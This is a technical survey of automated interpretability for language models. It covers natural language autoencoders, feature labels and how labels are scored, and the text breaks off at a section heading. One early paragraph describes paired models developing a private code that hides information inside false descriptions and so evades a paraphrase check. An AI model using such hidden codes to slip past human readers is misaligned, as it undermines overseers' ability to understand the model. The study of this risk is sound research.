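Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without known answers. Their system, which they developed at Anthropic, consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives the activations h from one layer at one token and writes a few paragraphs about them. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and produces a new list of activations, ĥ. Training reduces the average of

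‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder, with English text in place of a list of active features. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a system that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. They began by training both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text up to each token, which gave a fraction of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

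Anthropic used the system to investigate an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then looked for a cause and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

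The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were true more often than specific details, and that statements repeated over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The share of false statements stayed roughly constant during training, although the descriptions became more useful on tests with known answers. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions.

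The reconstruction error can be low even when the text is false, because the two models could share a private code in which a false sentence stands for some unrelated property of the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), however, pairs of models consistently developed private codes in an artificial setting where the researchers knew what the activations contained. Paraphrasing might not reveal such a code, because a paraphrase of a false sentence keeps its false content.

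Several later projects try to improve on these systems. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses a single model to describe the activations of several others, and does about as well as models that describe only their own activations. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) presents a training method meant to reduce false statements. The most recent, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), tests whether the descriptions reveal information that a model encodes but does not output, such as the native language of the writer of an English essay. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) is more critical, arguing that a description can let the reconstructor identify an activation without explaining what the network does with it.

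### Discovery, decision and evaluation

The parts of the loop correspond to Chomsky's three procedures if a unit's recorded activations take the place of the corpus and its label takes the place of the grammar:

| Chomsky's procedure | Part of the loop | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Explainer | activations | a label |
| Decision | Score with a threshold | activations and one label | accept or reject |
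| Evaluation | Comparison of two scores | activations and two labels | the better label |

The explainer is practical and mechanical. It returns a label for every unit, even those that have no short description, much as Chomsky's rule of cutting after every third phoneme always returns some morphemes. Bills and colleagues published a score with each label instead of claiming that the label was right because GPT-4 had produced it by the correct steps. They also scored the contractors' labels. Chomsky recommended this kind of separate test for every proposal.

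A threshold is weaker than a decision procedure, because several different labels for the same neuron can score above 0.8 and they cannot all be the best. The threshold is more like Yang's test of whether a rule is good enough. A low score is also ambiguous, because the label may be poor or the unit may have no good label.

Comparing two labels by their scores is the closest match, and Lee and colleagues used simulation this way to choose between prompts. But all four scores measure only fit and, unlike minimum description length, don't penalize long labels. A list of special cases could therefore score higher than a short general description. Paulo and colleagues think shorter labels are usually more useful and plan to take length into account.

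Natural language autoencoders come close in practice to Chomsky's example of finding the best grammar by exhaustive search. During training, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activations, and those with the smallest reconstruction error are reinforced. The baseline in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* trained for 500 rounds, with 256 activations per round and eight descriptions per activation, for a total of just over a million descriptions. The search is feasible because a language model generates mostly sensible English, whereas Chomsky's imaginary linguist would have tried every sequence of symbols.

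Labelling, the discovery step, also costs much less than scoring, although Chomsky ranked discovery as the most demanding of the three procedures. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features costs about $200 and that scoring those labels by detection costs about $5,900. The explainer can label features cheaply because it had already learned English and a great deal of general knowledge in training, which cost far more. Its task is also much smaller than writing a grammar, since a label is a sentence or two about one unit.

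### Top examples and Harris's environments

An explainer that labels a neuron by finding what passages have in common works somewhat like Harris's analysis by environments. Both start from a record of where a unit occurs and describe the unit by what those places share. Harris's alternative method, guessing an equation and looking for counterexamples, resembles the procedure in systems that revise their labels after testing them.

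But Harris wanted all of an element's environments, and the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly are a small and unusual selection. A linguist who saw *gain* in only five sentences, always as *the gain*, would class it as a noun and miss that it is also a verb. A label based on five excerpts can likewise miss other patterns that activate the neuron. Sampling weaker activations reduces this problem, though 40 passages are still a small part of the neuron's recorded activations.

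Harris's environments include what comes after an element as well as what comes before it. In a model like GPT-2, a neuron's activation can depend only on the current token and earlier ones, but it helps to determine the model's prediction of the next token. Labels based on input and labels based on output therefore each cover part of what Harris would have counted as an environment.

The largest difference is that the explainer relies on meaning. Harris grouped *take* and *gain* because both can occur before *-ing*, and tried not to rely on what they mean, whereas the explainer grouped *retreat* and *regression* because both involve going back. The distributional linguists distrusted this kind of judgment, and the explainer can go wrong where they feared an analyst would. For example, it could easily label the feature that picks out misspelled words such as *freind* as being about friends.

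Equations such as AN = N also connected Harris's classes into a system. An explainer labels each feature without access to the other features' labels. Even a complete set of labels would be more like a dictionary than a grammar, since it would not describe how the features work together to produce the model's output.

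## How stable the scores are and what they measure

Chomsky's argument that a procedure needs its own justification applies equally to the procedures that score labels, so researchers who judge labels by a score need some reason to trust the score.

A score is reliable if it stays about the same when researchers repeat the measurement under equally suitable conditions. It is valid if it measures what they take it to measure, in this case how well a label describes a feature. Chomsky's rule of cutting after every third phoneme is perfectly reliable, because any two linguists who apply it will make the same cuts, but it is not valid at all. Reliability is easier to test, because researchers only have to run the procedure again.

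### Repeating the measurement

To test reliability, van der Ben and colleagues scored features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used sparse autoencoders for Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model with 8 billion. Most experiments covered about 250 features. One experiment varied the corpus, using the Pile (a mixed collection that also supplied the autoencoders' training text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and computer code. Another used five random draws of ten passages from the 100 that activate a feature most strongly. A third compared two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, and a fourth compared each label with three paraphrases of it. Gemini Flash did all the scoring, by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity.

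They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = B / (B + W)

where B is the variance between features and W is the variance among repeated scores of the same feature. If W is small, a feature that scores higher than another will probably do so again. By a common convention, 0.75 or more is good and less than 0.5 is poor.

Suppose three features get the scores in the first column below, and a second draw then gives one of the two results on the right:

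| Feature | First draw | Second draw, stable case | Second draw, unstable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average is the same in both cases, but the intraclass correlation is about 0.96 in the stable case and about −0.98 in the unstable one, where A and C trade places. The correlation can be negative because researchers have to estimate B from the data, and the estimate falls below zero when each feature's own scores differ more than the features' averages do.

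These are the intraclass correlations for Pythia-160M:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Three of the four scores stay fairly stable when only the label's wording changes, as they should, since a paraphrase keeps the meaning. The fuzzing score does not, which suggests that the scorer's answers depend partly on word choice. No score is reliable when the passages change. On Apertus-8B, every reliability value for a new random draw of passages is below 0.2.

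In another experiment, van der Ben and colleagues compared three designs of sparse autoencoder, a kind of comparison for which researchers often use these scores. For simulation on Pythia-160M, they attribute 59% of the variation in scores to the random draw of ten passages and less than 7% to the design in their main text, but a table in their appendix gives 50% and 2%. By either set of figures, the draw affected the scores far more than the design did. The three designs had average simulation scores of 0.60, 0.68 and 0.76, while the averages of the five draws ranged from −0.12 to 0.52.

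That last range is surprisingly wide. If the researchers had sampled each feature's passages independently, random differences would mostly cancel out over 239 features, and the average would typically move by about 0.02. Something common to all the features in a draw probably changed too. Part of the 50% or 59% may therefore come from this experiment's setup, and other systems may be less sensitive to the draw.

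Changes in the labels cannot explain the instability. For one feature, all five draws led to nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and mathematical expressions. Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues found this pattern throughout the data and warn that researchers cannot judge a score's stability by whether the labels stay similar.

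Detection looks steadier than simulation partly because its scores are coarse. Each score comes from yes-or-no answers on ten active and ten inactive passages, so one changed answer moves it by 0.05. In the experiment with random draws, the standard deviation of the detection scores across features was also about 0.05, which means that a ranking of features by detection would often depend on a single answer.

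This is a problem for researchers who select the highest-scoring features for further study. Two random sets of ten features out of 239 share 0.4 features on average, and the ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another no more than that. But when only the wording of the labels changed, the overlap was 28 times what chance would give. This instability can be hard to see in average simulation scores, which ranged only from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four corpora even though the intraclass correlation was close to zero.

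Van der Ben and colleagues point out that changing the corpus can reveal something real about a feature. The explainer labelled one feature as specific bacteria, often in the context of infection, when given text from the Pile, and as descriptions of computer viruses when given computer code. The simulation scores were 0.87 and 0.79 respectively, and both labels may be correct about part of a broader concept of infection. A feature that scores well on one corpus and badly on another may be specialised, in which case the difference is not a measurement error. But specialisation does not easily explain why scores disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text.

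The experiments covered one layer of each model and one scorer, so they do not show how unstable scores are in general. Checking for instability takes little effort, though. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend scoring the same features on several random draws and distrusting the results if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5 or the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. They also ask researchers to report the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws and the explainer. Harris wanted linguists to make their choices explicit for much the same reason.

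### Passing the test without the label

A feature's score can stay similar across corpora while its label changes. One feature of Apertus-8B got simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82 on all four corpora, but its labels described headings, physical properties of objects, statements attributed to someone, and assembly code. Although each label may fit the passages it came from, the scores are no evidence that any of them describes the feature as a whole.

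One way to test validity is to compare the scorer with a rule that ignores the label. If the rule does as well, a high score is not by itself evidence for the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen runs this test on fuzzing results stored by Neuronpedia, a public website that collects features and their labels. Each stored run typically contains 25 passages with marked tokens, and the feature is active on 20 of them.

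Because the two groups differ in size, Chen uses balanced accuracy, the average of the two shares in the fuzzing formula. A scorer that accepts all 25 passages is right on 80% of them, but its balanced accuracy is (20/20 + 0/5) / 2, or 0.5, the same as guessing. A scorer that accepts 17 of the 20 active passages and rejects four of the five inactive ones gets (0.85 + 0.8) / 2, or 0.825. A mistake on an inactive passage lowers the score by 0.1, four times as much as a mistake on an active one.

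Neuronpedia's software cuts active passages to 17 tokens, usually with the strongest activation in the centre, so the marks almost always include the ninth token. In inactive passages, the software picks the marked positions with a random-number generator that it resets to the same starting point each time, and these positions almost never include the ninth.

Chen's rule answers yes whenever the ninth token has a mark, and uses neither the label nor the words of the passage. On 1,001 stored runs covering 500 random features of a small version of GPT-2, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the original scoring. A second rule uses only the number of marks, which averages 3.6 in inactive passages and 1.9 in active ones. It reached 0.969.

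The figure of 0.979 depends on marks that Chen had to reconstruct, because Neuronpedia stores the passages and the scorers' answers but not the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the software, inferring which version Neuronpedia had used. If the positions of the marks in the inactive passages were random, the first rule would reach 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The counting rule does not depend on those positions.

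Other systems have similar flaws. The current version of Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, no longer centres its passages by default, but it always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in an inactive passage. Only 4.3% of active passages have a mark there, so a rule that accepts a passage when the 25th token has no mark scores 0.978. Delphi also showed the explainer ten of the 50 test passages for every feature, because it used the same random starting point to choose examples for labelling and for testing.

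OpenAI's published data from 2023 list each neuron's five most strongly activating excerpts first. On 400 neurons, Chen got an average simulation score of 0.227 by predicting activity on every token of those five excerpts and none elsewhere, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 was not given the excerpts in that order, so it could not have used the rule.

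To check whether the scorers used the position of the marks as a shortcut, Chen looked for stored passages where it pointed to the wrong answer. The sample had only 16 per scorer, 11 active and five inactive. The three scorers accepted nine or ten of the 11 active passages and rejected all five inactive ones, so there is no sign that they relied on the ninth token. It is less clear whether they relied on the number of marks. Their accuracy tended to be higher on features where the counting rule also did well, but this could be because those features are easier to describe.

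Chen also built test passages without the position cue by cutting ordinary web text at random points. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of generating text. Over 49 features, Jev's average simulation score was 0.331 with the real labels. In a shuffled-label control, which gave each feature another feature's label, the average was 0.013, so the score depended almost entirely on having the right label. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, also scored much higher with real labels (0.194) than with shuffled ones (0.019).

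The labels in OpenAI's 2023 data pass the same check. Jev scored 0.197 on the 400 neurons with the original labels and 0.017 after Chen shuffled them. Scores around 0.2 are low, but they do contain information about the labels.

On Neuronpedia's stored passages, Jev had scored 0.478 for the same 49 features. The drop to 0.331 may be due partly to the missing cue and partly to the new passages being longer and more often inactive. The order of the features changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets. Chen therefore found no evidence that the cue had distorted the ranking. But on artificial data, the test detected a distortion only when the cue had a weight of at least 0.6 in the scores, so it could have missed a weaker effect.

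The shortcut is riskier when researchers train a scorer on such data. A small model that Chen trained on the stored passages scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without labels scored 0.438, so most of the first score did not require labels.

Chen recommends publishing the best label-free result next to every score, and proposes giving inactive passages the same pattern of marks as active ones. In 2026, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, two members of the team that introduced Delphi, had already proposed a way to evaluate sparse autoencoders without generating labels. Their method avoids the problem when the aim is to compare autoencoders, but it cannot test whether a particular label is correct.

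### Labels that are too broad

Even with clean test passages, a scoring formula may fail to penalise a bad label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so the correct label is "pet". Three possible scores rate four labels as follows:

| Label | Share of active pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that are active | Overlap |
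|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first score is the same for "pet" and "animal" because it uses only pictures that activate the neuron. The second is the same for "pet" and "dog". Only "pet" gets a perfect score on the third, which divides the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of the two.

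Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two general checks. Both start with the inputs that fit a correct label. The first check removes half of them at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The second adds as many random others, which imitates a label that is too broad. A useful score should fall by at least 0.001 in both cases. Of the 18 scores they tried on image and language networks, only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap in the table, and F1 and AUPRC, which also take both kinds of error into account.

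Balanced accuracy did not pass. It fell for nearly all units when the label was too narrow, but for only 54% when it was too broad. The reason is that most units are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on ten of 10,000 passages, and a label fits those ten and ten others. The label is twice as broad as it should be, yet its balanced accuracy is

(10/10 + 9,980/9,990) / 2 ≈ 0.9995

which is almost perfect. The overlap is 10/20, or 0.5. In practice, researchers do not test all 10,000 passages. If they use the ten active ones and ten random inactive ones, there is about a 1% chance that the sample includes any of the passages that the label wrongly covers. Detection and fuzzing usually work with samples like this, so they will often miss a label that is somewhat too broad. They can still catch a label that fits a large share of ordinary text.

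The correlation that OpenAI used in 2023 also often fails to penalize labels that are too broad when researchers compute it on a mixture of top and random excerpts. Oikarinen and colleagues found that making the label too broad lowered the correlation for only about 60% of units, compared with more than 99% on a uniform sample. The mixture has a much higher share of strong activations than a uniform sample, and a label that is too broad still fits all of those.

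Neural networks offer some clear cases for checking a score, like those Chomsky wanted for tests in linguistics. In a network that sorts pictures into named categories, each neuron in the last layer stands for one category by design. Oikarinen and colleagues used such neurons, and others with known meanings, to test how well each score ranks correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0, correlation reached 0.88, balanced accuracy 0.80, and correlation on top and random excerpts 0.66. Balanced accuracy is therefore fairly good at rejecting labels that are simply wrong, though it often fails to reject labels that are too broad. Nobody knows whether the scores would rank in the same order for units deep inside a network, where there are few clear cases.

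### Good scores for untrained networks

Researchers often take high scores as evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found something the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this inference on networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with random numbers. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, had Llama 3.1 70B label a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the labels.

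In many cases, the fuzzing and detection scores were close to those for the trained models. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random list of numbers for every token, so two occurrences of the same word got unrelated numbers. Fuzzing scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the scorer does not succeed on arbitrary input.

The control also suggests why the random networks did so well. A network with random weights still responds in a similar way each time it receives the same word, so a sparse autoencoder can find a direction for that word. In a Pythia model before training, one feature was active on *papers*, and its label correctly described the word as often referring to written documents. Such a label earns its high score because it does describe the feature, but the score doesn't measure what the network has learned. A linguist could run a similar check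 by applying a discovery procedure to a corpus with shuffled phonemes and seeing whether the resulting grammar looks any worse.

Heap and colleagues do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models. An earlier study of single-layer models found that scores did separate trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smallest models than in their larger ones.

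They found a clearer difference by measuring how many different tokens activate a feature. If p is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on a given token, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum covers all the distinct tokens. A feature that is active only on *papers* has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy tended to rise from the early layers to the later ones. In random networks it stayed low. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different words and still had labels with high scores. These are the features most likely to reflect something learned, and an average score hides them among the single-word features.

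A related test keeps the trained network but makes part of the autoencoder random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the directions of the features or their patterns of activation at random values. Learning the directions from the data added very little on three measures. The best partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when researchers used a few features to detect a known property of the text, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers edited features to change the network's output.

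## Circularity between units, labels and scores

Hockett kept grammatical facts out of the analysis of sounds to avoid circular reasoning. Automated interpretability may also be circular. Similar language models write and judge the labels, and the text that suggests a label often resembles the text used to test it. Researchers also judge features by how well a model can label them, and judge labels by how well they fit the features. Such circularity is vicious if a wrong answer would pass as easily as a right one. Otherwise, it may only make some mistakes harder to notice.

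### Similar models as writer and judge

Kim and colleagues call automated labelling a "self-referential loop". In their study, Llama 3.1 70B was one of three explainers and also the only scorer, so it may have favoured its own labels. They think the risk is small because the scorer only sorts passages and does not grade the labels.

This is mostly right, because the correct answers come from the network, where researchers record which passages activate a feature. A scorer that shares the explainer's mistake will therefore sort some passages wrongly. Suppose a feature responds to misspellings such as *freind*, but both models treat it as a feature for friendship. The scorer will reject passages with other misspellings, and the score will fall.

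A high score shows only that another language model can use the label, and people may understand the label differently. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that over 30% of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to". One of these labels, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could mean all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. If the explainer and the scorer interpret it the same way, the score can be high even though a person might choose the other meaning.

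The circularity is worse when a language model also supplies the correct answers. Computing purity, for example, requires a model to judge whether each passage expresses the labelled concept. Puri and colleagues checked several such raters against GPT-4o. The smaller GPT-4o mini agreed with it on 93% of passages without the concept and 79% of those that clearly expressed it, but on only 45% of those that partly did. Agreement between two OpenAI models cannot reveal mistakes that both make. Puri and colleagues suspect one such bias. A model may describe a feature for a concept in English text by the concept alone, but mention the language if the text is in another one.

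Using models from several companies helps only if the models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues used explainers from Meta, OpenAI and Google, but warn that these models might agree because they share a bias.

A more direct check is to give an explainer something that people can already describe correctly. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham et al., 2023) contains more than 2,000 small functions built for this. Some work on numbers or strings of letters. One returns the capital of any country outside South America and "undefined" for the rest. Others imitate a neuron by returning a number between 0 and 1 for how closely a word is related to a hidden topic. An agent built on GPT-4 chose inputs, looked at the outputs and revised its guess about what the function does. When the topic was road transport, the function returned 0.98 for *car*, 0.41 for *bicycle* and 0.001 for *airplane*. The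 agent then tried more vehicles and concluded that the function responds to ground transport.

The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often missed exceptions that applied to only a small part of the inputs. It also searched narrowly, because it tended to start with common words such as *apple* and *dog*, which are no help in discovering that the topic is arachnids. On the topic functions, it succeeded 56% of the time when it chose all its own inputs and 89% when it started from a list that included two relevant words.

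The result also depended on how Schwettmann and colleagues tested the answers. When they ran the agent's code for string functions, it gave exactly the right outputs for 23% of them. They also gave the agent's description in words to another language model, which had to choose the matching example from three. The agent succeeded on 82% of the functions by this test, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

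These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since current models are far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023. *FIND* also has a limit that better models do not remove, because people chose its functions for their short descriptions and a feature of a real network may not have one.

### Similar text as source and test

Before researchers used language models to write labels, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how easily people can misread a neuron. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and read the ten sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in each collection. For neuron 221, three of the collections gave three different impressions:

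| Collection | What the top sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | they ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages chosen for answering questions | they report historical events and begin with a date |
| Novels | someone takes an object out of a bag or pocket |

Anyone who had seen only the Quora questions would have labelled the neuron as responding to questions about songs. A test on more Quora questions would probably have confirmed the label.

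Two people then looked for patterns in the top sentences of 25 neurons and in random sets of sentences, without knowing which were which. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and in 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron had about 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. But Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions in BERT's activations, and both people found a pattern in 82% of the sets from those directions.

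This happens partly because BERT gives similar activations to similar sentences, so sentences on one topic form a cluster. The sentences furthest in any direction will often belong to the same cluster and share a topic, even if the direction has no meaning. The four collections also occupy different regions, and a simple classifier could usually identify which one a sentence came from. The cluster at the far end of a direction therefore changes with the collection.

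Testing a label on the kind of text that suggested it fairly tests how the unit behaves on that text. But using the result to support a claim about the unit in general is viciously circular, because a label that holds only for Quora questions would pass if it were tested only on Quora questions.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the problem can be reduced by studying neurons that raise the probability of a particular next token, which should behave more consistently, and by using a mixed corpus such as the Pile. It concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. Van der Ben and colleagues found sparse autoencoder features whose labels changed with the corpus, so these features have not removed the problem either. The same passages can even be used both to write a label and to test it, as happened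 when Delphi showed the explainer some of the test passages.

Another way to avoid the circularity is to write new text from the label. Huang and colleagues did this in 2023 for 300 of OpenAI's labels, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether it fit the label. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

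On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the examples that fit their labels, and the labels covered only 50% of the examples that activated the neurons. For instance, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on *Wednesday* but not *Thursday*. Labels with higher simulation scores did no better on the new test, but all 300 scores were so high that a difference would have been hard to detect.

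Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong label can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron is active only on *2000* and its label is "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five excerpts with the strongest activations and five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains *2001*, the chance that any of the five random ones does is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

The mistake therefore goes unnoticed in 99.5% of tests. When GPT-3.5 writes examples from the label, about half of them should contain *2001*.

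Newer labels can fail the same test. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as instructions for web development. Text written from that label did not activate the feature, but text written from a more specific label, which named the programming language Dart and some of its core objects, activated it strongly. Another feature had the label "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word *Hates* in film titles.

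### Features and labels that depend on each other

Kim and colleagues point out that a low score can mean that either the label or the feature is poor. Suppose a feature gets a low score for the label "mathematics". A narrower label would fix the problem if the feature responds only to calculus, but no short label will fit if it responds to calculus and birdsong. The scores also don't help much in choosing between dictionaries because, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, they barely distinguish one autoencoder design from another.

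Chomsky faced a similar problem with phonemes and morphemes, and proposed choosing the compatible pair that gives the simplest grammar overall. In interpretability, the pair is a dictionary of features and a set of labels, which are compatible if the labels fit the features. If many pairs are compatible, researchers need to rank whole pairs by something other than that fit. Otherwise, they could get high scores just by choosing units that are easy to label, as OpenAI did when it searched layer 10 of GPT-2 XL for such directions.

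There are many packages to choose from because training does not always produce the same features. Training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. They paired each feature of one with its closest counterpart in the other and measured the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

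Autoencoders for Pythia-160M with dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42% of them, while those for Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 features shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, but longer training increased the overlap.

A high-scoring label does not show that a feature will appear in another autoencoder. One feature in the Pythia experiment had a detection score of 0.865 for a label about abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest counterpart in the second autoencoder pointed in a very different direction and responded to small groups of letters inside longer words. On average, though, features that appeared in more of the autoencoders had higher-scoring labels.

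Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75% figure is not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, because the models and dictionary sizes differ and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

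Gerasimov and colleagues removed the stable features, those that kept reappearing, from the reconstructed activations. In a separate test, they removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their being active less often. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the network's next-token predictions much more. Of the labels for unstable features, 39% mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable ones. GPT-5 predicted from the label alone whether a feature was stable, with 88% accuracy. The labels therefore contain information about stability, although nobody used stability to write or score them.

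Taken together, the unstable features from one run cover nearly the same region of the network's activity as those from another, so they are not just noise. A person can give a location on a flat map as steps north and east or as steps along two diagonals, and both descriptions are complete. Similarly, two autoencoders can represent the same region with different features. Chao made much the same point about phonemes.

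### Features with holes in them

Some features look easy to label but have arbitrary exceptions. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature of Google's Gemma 2 2B model that is active on most words beginning with *s*, but not on *short*. Another feature, which responds to variants of *short*, represents the first letter of that word instead. Chanin and colleagues call this "feature absorption".

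The penalty on feature activity causes the hole. Suppose the network represents "starts with *s*" and "short" as two directions of length 1, at right angles to each other. The word *short* always involves both. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. The autoencoder could instead learn a "short" feature of length 1 that points halfway between the two directions. An activation of √2 on that feature rebuilds both parts, so the "starts with *s*" feature can stay at zero and the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the word perfectly, so training favours the second, in which the "starts with *s*" feature doesn't activate on *short*.

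Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in an artificial network with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one could occur only together with another, the more general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present. They then found absorption in all of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested for real language models. Changing the size of the dictionary or the strength of the penalty did not get rid of it. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses their test to compare new designs.

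Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a general feature divides into sensible parts. For example, one autoencoder had separate features for words beginning with a capital *L* and a lowercase *l*. With splitting, researchers can choose between two reasonable groupings, but absorption leaves them with a feature that is easy to mislabel.

Absorption also shows why fit alone is a poor guide. The label "words that begin with *s*, except *short*" would fit the Gemma feature better than "words that begin with *s*". A researcher who cared only about fit would accept the exception as part of the feature's meaning, although it is a defect in the feature.

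### Telling a bad label from a bad feature

Puri and colleagues designed their measures partly to separate these failures. Besides purity, they compute clarity and responsiveness. For clarity, a language model writes text from the label, and the researchers check whether this text activates the feature more than ordinary text does. For responsiveness, they compare ordinary passages that express the concept with ordinary passages that do not. Both use the formula

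|2p − 1|

where p is the probability that a passage with the concept has the higher activation. If p is 0.5, the score is 0, and if p is 0.8, it is 0.6.

One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was only "belt". Text written from that label rarely activated the feature, so clarity was low. Responsiveness and purity were high because the natural passages that activated it mentioned belts. This combination suggests that the label is vague. Another feature had low purity even though its label captured its main concept, which suggests that the feature also responds to other things.

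The separation is incomplete because Puri and colleagues allow a feature to cover unrelated topics as long as its label lists them all, so low purity can also mean that the label left something out. Their results still confirm that a single score can mislead. Among neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% with the highest simulation scores had lower purity than average and only slightly better clarity and responsiveness.

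The quality of the labels also depends on the dictionary. When the dictionary grew from 16,000 features to 65,000, average clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46. The researchers suspect that a larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, which makes the features harder for the explainer to describe accurately.

A test without labels can judge features on their own. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) show an evaluator five passages, four of which activate a feature to a similar degree, and ask the evaluator to find the fifth. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features of a small language model and were right 65% of the time on average. They were right more than 80% of the time for a third of the features and less than 30% of the time for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features much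 as they did, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

If people can find the odd passage out but the feature's label scores badly, the problem is probably the label. If they can't find it, a better label is unlikely to help. Three experts who used Kim and colleagues' software to review one autoencoder also attributed most failures to the features. But the test result still depends on which text is used, and random directions in BERT might well have passed. Even when people find a feature coherent, the network may not use it.

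### What could rank whole packages

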